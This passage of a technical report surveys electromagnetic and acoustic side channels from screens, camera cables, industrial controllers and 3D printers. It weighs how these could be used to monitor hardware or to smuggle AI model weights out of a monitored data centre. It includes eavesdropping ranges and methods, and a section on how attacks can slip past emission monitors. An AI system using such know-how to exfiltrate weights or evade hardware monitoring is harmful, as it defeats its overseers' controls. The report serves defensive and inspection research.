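The formula gives an upper limit, which is reached only if the sender encodes the message in the best possible way and the receiver knows the code. A chip that leaks by accident does not encode its data for a receiver, and most of what it emits is a repeating clock signal, which can be very strong and carry no information. MIRI cites an experiment in which software written to transmit through a computer's memory chips reached 100,000 bits per second through 15 centimetres of concrete. That was a covert channel, in which the sender deliberately helps the receiver. An accidental leak in the same band and noise would normally yield a tiny fraction of that rate.

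MIRI uses the ceiling to plan defences against smuggling data out of a monitored data centre. The ceiling is reassuring for bulk data, since copying a network of 70 billion one-byte weights at 1 kilobit per second would take almost 18 years. But a listener needs only two bits to learn which of four routines a warehouse robot is running, and even a very poor channel could deliver those in a few seconds.

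### Chips that do many things at once

The Hamming-distance model was developed on smartcards, which handle one small number at a time. An accelerator multiplies thousands of pairs of numbers at once, and a distant antenna receives the combined signal. Brier and colleagues showed that if an attacker can predict only l of m bits, the correlation is multiplied by √(l/m). If the attacker can predict only one of a thousand equal units, about 3 percent of the original correlation remains. The number of recordings needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so the attacker would need about a thousand times as many.

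Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, simulated the effect for a row of multiplying units in a neural-network chip. With more than 16 units running in parallel, the signal-to-noise ratio of any one of them approached zero, even though the simulation left out all outside noise. Such units often process the same input at the same moment with different weights, so their emissions are correlated, which undermines the formula's assumption that everything except the target is independent noise. Researchers have avoided this problem on real chips by putting a small probe over one part of the chip, which a listener several metres away cannot do.

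Parallel work does less harm to the clock model. Thousands of units that start and stop together change A(t) far more than one unit would, so the boundaries between a network's layers may stand out more clearly. The assumption of a single steady frequency holds less well, because manufacturers deliberately vary the frequency of many clocks slightly to meet interference rules, and GPUs change speed with their load. A GPU that serves several users at once mixes their activity patterns, and neighbouring GPUs of the same model run at nearly the same frequency, so an antenna across the room would receive overlapping signals from them.

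## Experiments on screens, cables and cameras

A screen's video signal is simpler than the signals in a busy chip. It carries pixels one after another in a fixed order, and repeats that order for each new picture. The oldest public experiments on compromising emanations were on screens, and the best evidence on robot cameras comes from applying the same physics to a camera's cable.

### Van Eck's terminals

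Wim van Eck worked at the research laboratory of the PTT, the Dutch post and telephone company, which began studying the problem in January 1983. Screens were then cathode-ray tubes, in which an electron beam sweeps across the glass line by line. The terminal amplifies the video signal to several hundred volts to control the beam, so this signal dominates the changing part of the terminal's radiation. Van Eck wrote in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* that this radiation closely resembles a television broadcast. An ordinary television set could show the terminal's picture, and an add-on costing about $15 kept the picture from drifting.

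At a standard measuring site, he got a clear picture from about 50 metres for terminals in plastic cases and about 10 metres for those in metal ones. None of the terminals exceeded the interference limits then proposed for office equipment.

Van Eck also estimated maximum distances of about 1 kilometre for plastic cases and 200 metres for metal ones. Those are 20 times the measured distances, and in the far field a signal is 26 dB weaker at 20 times the distance. He quantified only about 13 dB of the gain needed to make up for this, with 10 dB or more from a better antenna and up to 3 dB from helpful reflections. That gain would extend 50 metres to about 220. The rest would have to come from stronger emissions that he had found between the television broadcast bands.

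His team then tried it in the field. From a car park, they picked up the display of a word processor inside a building and photographed it on the television set in their car. The photographs convinced the sceptics in his organisation. In February 1985 they repeated the test in London with the BBC, using a van with a 10-metre mast. Many people watched, and nobody asked what they were doing. The team withheld what it had read, so no distance or error rate is available for either test. The most convincing evidence may be several complaints that the Dutch radio authorities had received from people whose televisions were accidentally showing information from a nearby travel agency.

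Van Eck also tested whether a roomful of terminals would hide the signal from any one of them. It did not, because even two terminals of the same type radiated most strongly at different frequencies. At least for screens, this is evidence against the idea that similar machines in one hall mask each other's emissions.

### Why a repeated picture is an easy target

Around 2000, Markus Kuhn began studying electromagnetic emanations at Cambridge, using a professional TEMPEST receiver in an ordinary unshielded office. A screen redraws the same picture dozens of times a second, so an eavesdropper can average the copies to reduce noise.

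According to Kuhn's *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*, the exact timing needed for averaging also lets a listener separate one computer from its neighbours. Each computer takes its timing from its own quartz crystal, and no two crystals run at exactly the same speed. If the listener matches one computer's timing, the picture from an identical computer beside it slides sideways and blurs into an even background. A timing difference of one part in a million makes a picture of a million pixels slide by about 60 pixels a second.

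Text is also easier to recover than other images. A cathode-ray screen leaks mostly where the beam switches on or off, so an eavesdropper sees outlines. Letters consist largely of sharp vertical edges, and people can read them with pieces missing. Photographs have softer edges and are much harder to recognise.

### Flat panels and television sets

Text on a flat-panel display can be read from its emanations, although flat panels run at low voltages, have no electron beam, and many people believed they were safe. Kuhn (2004), in *Electromagnetic Eavesdropping Risks of Flat-Panel Displays*, tested a Toshiba laptop in an office building where more than a hundred other computers were running. At 3 metres, text was readable from a single frame. He then moved the antenna 10 metres away, with two offices and three plasterboard walls in between. Twelve frames, recorded in 160 milliseconds, gave an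 easily readable window of text.

The signal was 18 dB weaker at the second position. Kuhn attributed 10 dB of that to distance and the rest to the walls, at 2 to 3 dB each. The leak came from the cable, about 30 centimetres long, that carries the picture through the laptop's hinge, while the panel itself gave off almost nothing.

Kuhn also tested a desktop monitor connected by a DVI cable from 3 metres away. DVI, a digital video link, recodes each colour value before sending it, which made the leaked text harder to read but did not hide it. The strongest signals came from colour combinations he had chosen because their bit patterns differed as much as possible, and ordinary black text on white gave a considerably weaker signal. Text in some colour combinations was invisible at one frequency but readable at another, so a failed attempt at one frequency does not show that a screen is safe.

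*Compromising Emanations of LCD TV Sets* (Kuhn, 2013) examines whether an inspector enforcing television licences could detect a modern set by comparing its emissions with the known broadcast. Kuhn recorded four sets from 1 to 2 metres away in an unshielded laboratory. Three leaked a clear signal related to the picture. The fourth set's signal was barely recognisable beyond 1 to 2 metres until he removed a ferrite ring, a small magnetic collar that suppresses stray currents, from its internal cable.

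All four television sets received the same broadcast standard, but no two drew their lines at the same rate. Some were designed to vary their clock speed to meet interference rules, and most jumped slightly out of step between pictures. Kuhn concluded that averaging would be difficult and that an automatic detector based on the broadcast was hard to envisage. An inspector of AI hardware could face the same problem, because knowing a machine's input is not enough to predict its emissions if they also depend on the maker's undocumented design choices.

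In 2007 Kuhn also found by chance that the graphics chip in a Dutch electronic voting terminal was sending an undistorted black-and-white copy of the screen out over its power lines.

### Longer distances and more screens

Later groups worked with newer displays and cheaper, more portable receivers. *Realistic eavesdropping attacks on computer displays with low-cost and mobile receiver system* (Elibol, Sarac and Erer, 2012) reports capturing display emissions from about 50 metres. It says all earlier published demonstrations had stopped at 10 metres, which overlooks van Eck's longer-range measurement. Long and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment that reached 80 metres with a better antenna, filters and software. *Differential Signaling Compromises Video Information Security* (2020) reports tests of an ultra-high-definition display, three HDMI cables and two notebooks, all at 10 metres. It found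 that the leaked signal varies in frequency as well as in strength, which gives an eavesdropper more to use than earlier work had assumed.

De Meulemeester, Scheers and Vandenbosch (2019), in *A Quantitative Approach to Eavesdrop Video Display Systems*, recovered the different images on three identical monitors from a single recording, without knowing the monitors' resolution or timing in advance. The antennas were about 5 metres away in a semi-anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb reflections and keep out other signals. In an earlier test among other electronic equipment, any part of the leak that shared a frequency band with a telecommunications service was almost undetectable. However, a screen leaks across a very wide range of frequencies, so some of its signal will probably fall in a band without such interference.

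### Reading text with neural networks

HDMI, the common cable for monitors, uses the same encoding as DVI, and older software recovers little from its emissions. *Electro-Magnetic Side-Channel Attack Through Learned Denoising and Classification* (2019) was an early attempt to apply deep learning to the problem, but it handled only snippets of a few characters.

In *Deep-TEMPEST*, Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024) trained a network to turn the received signal directly into a picture of the screen. To measure success, they ran text-recognition software on the original and recovered pictures and counted the characters that differed. With the earlier software, 92.2 percent of characters were wrong. Their best network cut this to 29.8 percent, averaged over 300 real recordings. They expect a human reader could fill in most of the rest from context, though they did not test this.

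The conditions were favourable, with the antenna close to the cable, at an unstated distance, and every training recording taken from one monitor at one resolution. In an example at another resolution, half the characters were wrong. In simulated tests, fonts that the network had not seen raised the error rate from about 30 to 48.7 percent, and further training on samples of those fonts lowered it again.

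Preparation is getting easier, however. A network trained only on simulated signals misread 49.4 percent of characters in real recordings. After further training on about 90 real recordings, it misread 35 percent.

The network also did badly on Greek letters and other symbols that were rare in its training material. This matters for industrial screens, which show mostly numbers, because a reader can often correct a misspelt word but cannot tell from a temperature reading alone that a 3 should have been an 8.

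### Slower cables and keyboards

Factories also use much slower links than HDMI, such as RS-232, an old type of serial cable still found on industrial equipment. Kuhn's 2003 review of the open literature mentions an experiment in which Peter Smulders showed that even shielded RS-232 cables leak signals that can be picked up at a distance. Each time the signal switches between 0 and 1, the cable and the equipment at its ends oscillate briefly and radiate. Kuhn also records a claim that someone standing near a cash machine could pick up card data and PINs with fairly simple radio equipment. The claim came from the designer of a commercial jamming device, who had a financial interest in it, and nobody had published a detailed account of such an attack.

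Researchers have studied wired and wireless keyboards too. A keyboard sends each keystroke only once, so a listener cannot average repeated copies of the signal, as they can with a screen.

### Cameras

A camera's image sensor sends its picture to the processor pixel by pixel and row by row, typically 30 times a second, over a short cable that acts as an antenna. Long and colleagues found that a camera's signal is weaker than a monitor's, with voltage swings under half a volt compared with 3.3 volts for HDMI, and that its cable is shorter.

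The brightness of a pixel in the raw recovered picture roughly follows the number of bits that flip as the sensor sends it, as in the Hamming-distance model. A bright window comes out dark because the sensor sends saturated pixels as an unbroken run of 1s, with hardly any flips. Colour disappears, and smooth walls show contour lines that are not in the scene. The researchers trained a neural network to undo these distortions.

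They tested 12 unmodified products. The greatest distance at which they could still recover an intelligible picture varied widely:

| Devices | Number tested | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 4 | 1 to 30 centimetres |
| Home security cameras | 6 | 50 centimetres to 5 metres |
| Dash cams | 2 | 2.5 to 3 metres |

They attribute most of this variation to cable length and shielding. In a separate test, they could recover pictures from 50 centimetres away with a 3-centimetre cable, from 2.7 metres with a standard 15-centimetre cable, and from 4.5 metres with a 50-centimetre cable. If the same holds for robots, a camera at the end of a long unshielded cable would be more exposed than one mounted beside its processor.

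The recovered pictures were rough. With the antenna 1 centimetre away, an automatic detector found 17 to 70 percent as many faces in them as in the originals, depending on which of the 12 products was tested. The low scores are partly explained by the network having been trained on a different camera. Even so, with an antenna outside an office and 1.5 metres from a home security camera, the researchers could see a person asleep on a couch.

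Some of what the network adds is guesswork. It sometimes garbles small text, and it can only infer colours from its training pictures, so a tie may come out the wrong colour. These errors may not matter to an eavesdropper, but an inspector could not rely on the picture as an accurate record of what the camera saw.

The product closest to a robot was a camera module connected to an Nvidia Jetson Nano, an earlier board in the family of compact modules that robot builders use. The face score was 35 percent with a network trained on another board and camera, and 69 percent with one trained on the Jetson's own emissions. Both figures came from a bare board on a bench, with no motors and nothing moving.

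This method cannot rebuild pictures from webcams that compress the video before sending it over USB, as many do. In a closed-set test, the researchers could still match a Logitech webcam's emissions to one of 100 known face images with 90 percent accuracy.

Detecting a camera is easier. *CamRadar* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used emissions to search for 19 hidden cameras, with a detection rate of 93 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 4 percent, in under 17 seconds.

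Long and colleagues cite earlier work on eavesdropping on audio chips and on detecting hidden voice recorders. They expect most other sensors to be easier targets than cameras because those sensors send less data and usually don't encode it, but they did not test this.

### From a quiet room to a factory floor

These experiments show that a fast digital link can leak a recognisable picture over several metres, sometimes through a wall, and that other machines of the same kind nearby do little to hide the signal. Kuhn's office was a reasonably realistic setting, and van Eck's car park and van were more realistic.

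None of these groups reports a test on a factory floor, and it is not obvious how much worse the results would be there. Motor drives make most of their noise at low frequencies, while the camera signals that Long and colleagues used were above 150 megahertz, so the drives may interfere less than phones and wireless networks. That is a guess based on the frequencies, and nobody in these studies tested it with a drive running.

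Movement is probably a bigger obstacle. In the experiments, the camera filmed images on a monitor, and successive frames were averaged to reduce the noise. The view from a camera on a moving arm changes with every frame, so its frames can't be averaged in this way. Without averaging over ten frames, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10 dB lower, which in the far field cuts the range to about a third. The arm also keeps turning the cable relative to the antenna. At 40 centimetres, the recovered pictures were much worse over half of the circle around the camera, although at 3 centimetres the angle made little difference.

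A robot's metal body may weaken the emanations further. In van Eck's tests, a metal case cut the range from 50 metres to 10, equivalent to about 14 dB of shielding. But a robot's cables often run outside its body. The published distances are also not upper limits. Long and colleagues used mid-range equipment and expected a longer range with better antennas and filters.

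## Experiments on industrial controllers

The emissions of a programmable logic controller (PLC) carry traces of the instructions its processor is running. Most researchers who recorded them wanted to check whether a controller was still running the program its owner had installed. Nearly all of this work is defensive, aimed at detecting changes rather than extracting secrets.

Stuxnet prompted much of the research. This malware replaced the programs on PLCs at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and damaged about a fifth of the centrifuges they controlled. Most PLCs have too little memory for antivirus software, and operators are reluctant to add anything that might slow a control program. An attacker who takes over a controller can also disable any security software that runs on it. A sensor outside the controller causes no delay, and the attacker cannot reach it through the controller.

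### Why a PLC suits the method

A PLC runs one short program in a loop, and engineers call each pass a scan cycle. *Side-channel based intrusion detection for industrial control systems* (Van Aubel, Papagiannopoulos and colleagues, 2017) explains that a PLC puts off low-priority work such as network traffic while its program runs, so that the program always finishes in time. Few other tasks therefore interrupt the loop. According to *Watch Me, but Don't Touch Me!* (Han, Etigowni and colleagues, 2017), control programs also tend to have few branches, so it is often possible to list every route through the program in advance.

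Van Aubel and colleagues found that the same instructions with the same inputs varied slightly in running time from one pass to the next. They discarded about 10 percent of their recordings because interruptions had distorted them.

A monitor uses recordings of the controller running normally as its baseline. It measures how far each new recording departs from this baseline and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. It can therefore flag a recording that matches no known behavior, which the closed-set classifiers used on camera scenes and robot movements cannot do.

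A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more normal recordings. Researchers often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks missed equals the share of normal recordings flagged. Another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal recording. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.

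### Tests on commercial controllers

For his US Air Force dissertation, *Radio Frequency Based Programmable Logic Controller Anomaly Detection* (2013), Stone used a near-field probe to record ten Allen-Bradley SLC-500 controllers running short programs he had written, and then altered versions of those programs. With the signal no stronger than the noise, the equal error rate was 10 percent or less on all ten controllers after he transformed the recordings mathematically, but on none of them with untreated recordings. Stone calls the 10 percent benchmark arbitrary. It is also lenient, since a monitor that misses one attack in ten and flags one normal recording in ten would be of little use in a plant.

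He also tested whether emissions could expose counterfeit hardware by training a classifier on five of the controllers and presenting the other five as impostors. With a much cleaner signal, at 15 dB, the average equal error rate was about 1.3 percent.

Power fingerprinting, a related technique, checks a device's behaviour by measuring physical signals such as its power use or emissions. Another early study, *Detecting Malicious Software Execution in Programmable Logic Controllers Using Power Fingerprinting*, reports that the technique detected malware similar to Stuxnet on a Siemens S7 controller.

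Van Aubel and colleagues tested how small a program change they could detect. They took a Siemens S7-317 out of its casing and fixed a probe over the processor. The program kept a simulated water level between two limits by switching pumps on and off. They wrote two sabotaged versions that took as long to run as the original, because a change in running time would have been easy to spot. One reversed a comparison, so the controller reported low water when the level was fine. The other raised the upper limit from 10 to 12, so the water could overflow without warning.

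The best statistical model separated the reversed comparison from the original perfectly. For the changed limit, the equal error rate was 13 percent, and simpler methods did no better than guessing. A reversed comparison makes the processor run a different instruction, while a changed limit alters only a number. The two limits, 10 and 12, are 1010 and 1100 in binary. Both contain two 1s, so a chip that clears its register before each write would flip the same number of bits for either, and the Hamming-distance model would predict no difference. The statistical model's partial success must have come from something else in the emissions.

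In the same experiment, the simulated water level had 16 possible values. In 93 percent of cases, a simple comparison of recordings correctly identified the route the program had taken, but it identified the exact water level in less than 20 percent. Random guessing would get the level right about 6 percent of the time. Even with a probe on the chip, the emissions revealed roughly what the controller was doing but very little about the measurement it was acting on.

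To make their experiment easier, Van Aubel and colleagues added an instruction to the program that signalled when the part of interest began. They admit that this would not be an option in real operation.

Han and colleagues placed a sensor one millimetre from a chip on an Allen-Bradley CompactLogix controller. They ran ten programs, including a sorting routine, an encryption routine and a standard feedback controller, with average run times of 2 to 18 milliseconds. To build their monitor, Zeus, they recorded 100 passes along every possible route through each program and trained a neural network on the recordings. Zeus identified the correct route 94 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the program, and distinguished legitimate runs from malicious ones with 98.9 percent accuracy.

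Only one of these tests, by the company Red Balloon Security, used an antenna at any distance from a commercial controller. In *Utilizing electromagnetic emanations for out-of-band detection of unknown attack code*, Boggs, Chau and Cui (2018) placed the antenna about 30 centimetres from an Allen-Bradley 1756-EWEB, a module that plugs into the same rack as the controller's other parts, connects them to the network and serves web pages. The module does not normally run the control program, and its workload is more varied than a fixed loop, which makes it harder to monitor than the processor that Van Aubel and colleagues chose. The foreign code was a program that searches the module's memory, a step in many attacks. The monitor looked for persistent signals that matched nothing it had recorded before. In the largest test, it could catch all 495 intrusions, but with many false alarms.

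### Tests on small boards

Other groups used hobby or development boards running the kind of program a controller might run. These boards are cheaper than PLCs and easier to tamper with, but usually have simpler hardware.

*IDEA* (Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2019) included a robot arm among its targets, but the 3-metre distance in its summary comes from a different experiment. That experiment measured a development board running three small benchmark programs from 1, 2 and 3 metres away. The researchers infected some runs with ransomware, with code that floods a network with messages, or with a small alteration to the program. The AUC for detecting infected runs was above 0.99 for all three programs at 1 and 2 metres, and fell to about 0.98 for two of them at 3 metres.

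Small alterations were the hardest to find. For two of the programs, the monitor caught all of them with no more than 1 percent false positives. For the third, catching all of them meant a false positive rate of up to 12 percent, a figure based on only nine altered runs. When the researchers added noise to the signal, the AUC was still 0.95 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB but fell to 0.67 at 5 dB.

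The other experiment used an Arduino Uno to run a syringe pump, a temperature controller for a soldering iron and a small robot arm, with a magnetic probe near the board. The attacks made the pump dispense a random amount, corrupted the controller's record of past temperatures, and changed the speed of the arm's motors at random. The malicious code accounted for less than 0.01 percent of the running time. The monitor caught every attack and raised no false alarms.

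Khan and colleagues tested only 25 clean recordings for each of the three systems. A monitor that raises false alarms on 11 percent of clean recordings would still raise none in 25 about one time in twenty. They also monitored the software that commanded the arm, not the arm's motion, so they would not have detected a worn joint or a blocked gripper.

*Waves of Knowledge* (Amar, Navanesan and colleagues, 2023), from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, compared emissions with power use, measured simultaneously on the same device. The device was a development board with a Nordic processor. It ran an aircraft collision-avoidance program with 24 possible paths through the code, adapted to repeat like a PLC program. The attacks added five to ten instructions or leaked one byte of data.

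| | Emissions | Power use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct route identified | 91 percent | 78 percent |
| AUC for detecting attacks | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Preparation | Search for the best spot on the board, repeated when the hardware changes | Shut down the device and cut into its circuit |
| Behaviour in heavy noise | Worse | Better |

The probe gave cleaner results because it picked up only one component, while the power supply reflects the activity of the whole board. But when the researchers added strong artificial noise, measuring the power supply gave better results, so it may be the better method in a factory.

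Amar and colleagues' classifier sometimes confused routes that differed by only a few instructions. They argued that this was not a concern because malware for controllers is typically about 2 kilobytes and would stand out much more. That is probably true of malware that adds code, but the argument doesn't cover an attack like the changed water limit, which adds none.

### Adding noise

Vedros, Makrakis and colleagues (2021) write in *On the Limits of EM Based Detection of Control Logic Injection Attacks*, published by the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, that most earlier studies had ignored the noise of a real plant. They tested an Arduino Mega running a program that fills a tank, with an electromagnetic probe on top of the processor. They inserted a single instruction into the program, which is about the smallest possible code injection attack. Even an instruction that does nothing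 delays everything after it by one clock cycle, which shifts the rest of the recording.

Without added noise, the AUC was about 0.95. It hardly changed with noise added down to a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB. At 0 dB, where signal and noise are equally strong, it dropped to between 0.59 and 0.70, depending on the instruction, and below 0 dB the monitor was useless. A standard denoising method brought the AUC back to about 0.95 or higher, even when the noise was ten times as powerful as the signal.

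At the highest noise level, the cleaned-up recordings scored 0.97, slightly better than the recordings that had never had noise added. Vedros and colleagues call the result peculiar and say it needs further investigation. One possible reason is that the added noise was white noise, which is random and spread evenly across frequencies, while the program's signal was the same in every recording. Much of the noise in a factory comes from motor drives that switch at regular intervals, and a method that separates a regular signal from random noise may not separate two regular signals as well. Vedros and colleagues did not test this.

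### False alarms

Suppose a monitor checks a recording one second at a time and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal seconds. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the monitor raises 864 false alarms a day, or one every 100 seconds. If the plant suffers one real attack a year, operators will receive about 315,000 false alarms for each real one, and they will stop checking them long before the year ends. To limit false alarms to one a week, the monitor can wrongly flag only one normal second in 604,800.

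Checking every scan cycle increases the number of false alarms. A program that takes 10 milliseconds runs 8.64 million times a day, so a false-alarm rate of one in a million gives eight or nine false alarms a day.

Raising an alarm only after several suspicious seconds in a row would reduce false alarms. If mistakes were independent, requiring two in a row would cut 864 false alarms a day to about 9, and requiring three would cut them to about one every 12 days. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because whatever causes a mistake in one second is often still there in the next. The monitor would also miss intrusions shorter than the required wait.

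Boggs and colleagues address this problem most directly, because they counted false alarms over millions of events instead of reporting only accuracy. An event is one labelled stretch of activity, such as a web request or a period of idling. The table gives the number of false alarms at the threshold that caught every attack.

| Modules used for testing | Normal events | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
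| Same module as in training, same day | 88,703 | 17 | 0.02 percent |
| Same module, different day | 177,406 | 34 | 0.02 percent |
| Different module, different day | 709,624 | 570 | 0.08 percent |
| Eleven new modules | 3,634,275 | 183,470 | 5.0 percent |
| Eleven new modules, with better recognition of start-up | 3,634,275 | 61,445 | 1.7 percent |

In the last row, the monitor raised about 124 false alarms for each real attack, although its AUC was 0.999. Boggs and colleagues called the number of false positives "unacceptable for production use."

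Boggs and colleagues traced the false alarms to three causes. When a module starts up, it gives off so many changing signals that the monitor had trouble learning them all. Two of the eleven new modules were much noisier than the rest and caused most of the trouble, which largely went away when each module had its own threshold. Sometimes the attack produced only a weak signal, so the threshold that detected it also flagged ordinary noise. They regard this last cause as a basic limitation of their method, since it can detect only attacks that produce substantial new signals.

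Khan and colleagues reduced false alarms by averaging the mismatch over a short stretch of recording, but this also makes the monitor less sensitive to attacks shorter than that stretch. Van Aubel and colleagues describe two ways to use their system, constant monitoring and occasional spot-checks by an engineer who brings the equipment. They thought spot-checks more likely because the equipment is expensive, and fewer checks would also mean fewer false alarms. An attacker might try to run the hidden program only between visits, but it would need instructions to check whether a visit was under way, and those would show up in the emissions. Han, Amar and Vedros, each with colleagues, report accuracy or AUC but do not work out how many false alarms an operator would face.

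### The baseline problem

All of these monitors compare a controller with a record of its own normal behaviour, so the controller must be known to be clean when the recording starts. Khan and colleagues assume that it is. Stone worried that chips from overseas factories might arrive with hidden or counterfeit parts. If every controller of a model contained such parts, the monitor would record the fault as normal.

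The baseline also has to include rare events. Van Aubel and colleagues give the example of a power-grid controller that might open a circuit breaker once in several years. The monitor should not raise an alarm when it does. But the number of routes through a program grows very quickly as decisions are added. Khan and colleagues calculate that twenty nested yes-or-no decisions can give more than a million routes, so they aimed to cover most of them and hoped that the rest would be rare or brief. For complicated programs, Van Aubel and colleagues suggest checking smaller pieces separately and using another method to confirm that the pieces run in the right order.

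Van Aubel and colleagues say that the owner should record a new baseline after each legitimate program change, because the old one no longer applies. Zeus automates this step. It intercepts each new program on its way to the controller, works out the possible paths through it, and runs them with the controller's outputs switched off so that no machinery moves. A plant would have to stop the process or use a spare controller during these runs. The design also assumes that the network link for uploading programs is trustworthy. If an attacker took over the operators' computer and sent a malicious program over that link, Zeus would presumably add it to the baseline.

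Differences between units also make monitoring harder. Stone could tell controllers of the same model apart, which is useful for catching counterfeits but also means that a baseline recorded on one controller does not quite fit another. In Red Balloon's tests, changing the day did not affect the false-alarm rate, but changing the module raised it about fourfold, and eleven modules not used to develop the method raised it far more. Moving a module to another slot in its rack also sometimes made the results much worse. An owner can deal with these differences by calibrating the monitor for each unit, though this takes extra work.

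None of these studies reports a trial in a running plant. Van Aubel and colleagues worked in an ordinary office. Red Balloon's engineers deliberately left their surroundings and the exact antenna distance uncontrolled, but they had no heavy machinery nearby either. Amar and colleagues describe their own conditions as ideal. Van Aubel and colleagues thought that the cost of fitting sensors, along with other difficulties, might limit their system to the most critical equipment. In *Reading Between the Signals*, Vedros, Squires and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 50 similar methods and still list environmental noise among the main challenges, along with aligning the recordings and building models that work on larger systems.

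Some attacks leave the baseline intact. Van Aubel and colleagues describe an attacker who deletes the code that shuts a process down in an emergency but keeps the check for one. Until an emergency occurs, the controller runs the same instructions as before. Han and colleagues exclude attacks that feed the controller false sensor readings, because the program then runs as its designers intended, but on false data.

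### Controllers that follow a neural network

None of these groups tested a controller that takes its commands from a neural network, so we can only infer whether such a controller would have a stable baseline. This probably depends on where the network runs.

In many robots, the network runs on a separate computing module and sends target positions to a motion controller, whose own program does not change. In each cycle, the controller reads the target, compares it with the joint's actual position, calculates a correction and drives the motor. It runs mostly the same instructions whatever the target, and the Siemens experiment suggests that emissions depend much more on the instructions than on the numbers. The baseline could therefore be fairly stable, but it would have to cover more paths through the program than the baseline of a machine that repeats one movement, because varied commands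 will sooner or later trigger speed limits, emergency stops and other branches that a fixed routine never reaches.

But a stable baseline would be less useful here, because the decision that matters is in the data, where these monitors are weakest. If the network sends a dangerous command that is within the controller's limits, the controller will carry it out by running its usual program, and the monitor will detect nothing wrong. Han and colleagues accept the same gap for false sensor readings.

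If the controller runs the network itself, the effect on monitoring is harder to predict. A network of fixed size usually does the same calculations in the same order for every input, so its timing could be more regular than that of an ordinary program with many branches. A network that plans a varying number of steps would be less regular. Either kind would probably need a larger chip than a traditional PLC has, with several processor cores and a full operating system, both of which make monitoring harder. Khan and colleagues could reliably detect an insertion of about 200 instructions on a board without an operating system, but needed about 800 on a board running Linux.

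Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage*, monitored each core of a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small four-core computer, by placing a probe where the other cores interfered least. They distinguish idle cores, cores that repeat a task exactly, cores that repeat it with small variations in timing, and cores doing irregular work. Exact repetition produces sharp peaks in the spectrum of the emissions, and small variations in timing spread those peaks out. Irregular work, which Bae and colleagues note has received little study, produces a broad smear with few distinct features. They also assume that the chip runs at a fixed speed, but many processors that run neural networks vary their speed.

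Retraining the network changes its weights but usually leaves the order of the calculations as it was, so the new network would look much like the old one to a monitor that follows the program's timing. The owner might therefore not need to record a new baseline after each retraining, but the monitor might also fail to detect that somebody had replaced the weights with malicious ones. Replacing millions of weights could leave a clearer trace than changing one water limit from 10 to 12, but these experiments do not measure how much clearer.

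## Experiments on motors, 3D printers and robot arms

A controller's emissions mostly reveal which instructions it is running. The magnetic fields and sound from motors change with the movement. Researchers first tried to work out movements from these signals on desktop 3D printers, which are cheap, move in simple ways and follow a design that the owner may want to keep secret.

A desktop 3D printer melts a plastic thread and lays it down through a moving nozzle, layer by layer. It follows commands in a language called G-code. A typical command gives the next position, the speed and the amount of plastic to push out. Anyone who recovers the commands can print a copy of the object, even if the owner encrypted the design on its way to the printer.

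### Counting steps

Desktop 3D printers usually move with stepper motors. *My Smartphone Knows What You Print* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2016) describes how these work. A toothed iron rotor sits inside a ring of electromagnets. The driver powers the magnets in turn, and each time the rotor turns by a small, fixed angle to line its teeth up with the powered magnet. The number of steps gives the distance moved, the step rate gives the speed, and the order in which the magnets switch on gives the direction. Each axis has its own motor, so a listener who can tell the motors apart can follow the nozzle without seeing it.

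In *Encryption is Futile*, Gatlin, Belikovetsky and colleagues (2021) reconstructed printed objects from the current in the motor wires of a Lulzbot Taz 6 printer, which they measured with clamp-on sensors. Each peak in the current moved a motor by one step, which shifted the nozzle sideways by 0.16 millimetres. The motor's construction fixes the size of every step, so small errors do not build up over a long print. Across ten objects, the average error in distance was 0.79 percent. A cube and a throwing star were reproduced perfectly, but some of the more complex objects had visibly misaligned layers.

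The lowest reported error, 0.07 percent for a wrench, appears to have a misplaced decimal point. The step counts in the results give about 0.7 percent, which would raise the average error to nearly 0.9 percent, though the reconstruction would still be very good.

The sensors were attached to the printer's wiring, so the realistic attacker is a dishonest print shop or employee. Gatlin and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could install any sensors. Their result is best read as a measure of the information a stepper motor leaks to someone with full access to it.

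### Listening from beside the printer

The first practical attack used sound. According to Gatlin and colleagues, Al Faruque and others in 2016 correctly identified which axis of a 3D printer was moving 78 percent of the time and misjudged the length of movements by about 18 percent. The printed object was a simple outline with nothing inside it.

Song and colleagues replaced the professional recorder of that study with an ordinary phone, placed within 20 centimetres of an Ultimaker 2 Go printer. From the phone's microphone recordings, they could distinguish movement along the two horizontal axes, because the motors for each axis drive different mechanisms. They could not reliably distinguish left from right by sound, because a stepper motor sounds almost the same in both directions. For that they used the phone's magnetic sensor, which normally serves as a compass, because each direction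 produced its own pattern in the readings.

The researchers cut the recordings into 200-millisecond pieces and classified each one. Their program recognised a change of layer 99.9 percent of the time and the axis about 94 percent of the time. It identified the direction correctly 91 percent of the time on one axis and 94 percent on the other. It then multiplied time by speed to get distance, which worked because the printer used only a few fixed speeds that the researchers had given the program in advance.

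At the printing speed Song and colleagues chose, the nozzle moves 0.6 millimetres in 200 milliseconds. If their program gets the direction of one such movement wrong, every later point in the drawing is 1.2 millimetres out of place. They report an average error of 5.9 percent for a rectangle and 9.7 percent for a more complex shape. However, their measure compares each small movement with the original and deliberately ignores shifts of the whole drawing, so it understates the kind of error their method is most likely to make. They reduced the remaining errors in the complex shape by averaging its layers, which was possible because all ten had the same outline.

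The error for the rectangle rose from 5.9 percent at 20 centimetres to 12.9 percent at 30 and 34.5 percent at 40. Song and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the magnetic signal, which weakens with the cube of the distance.

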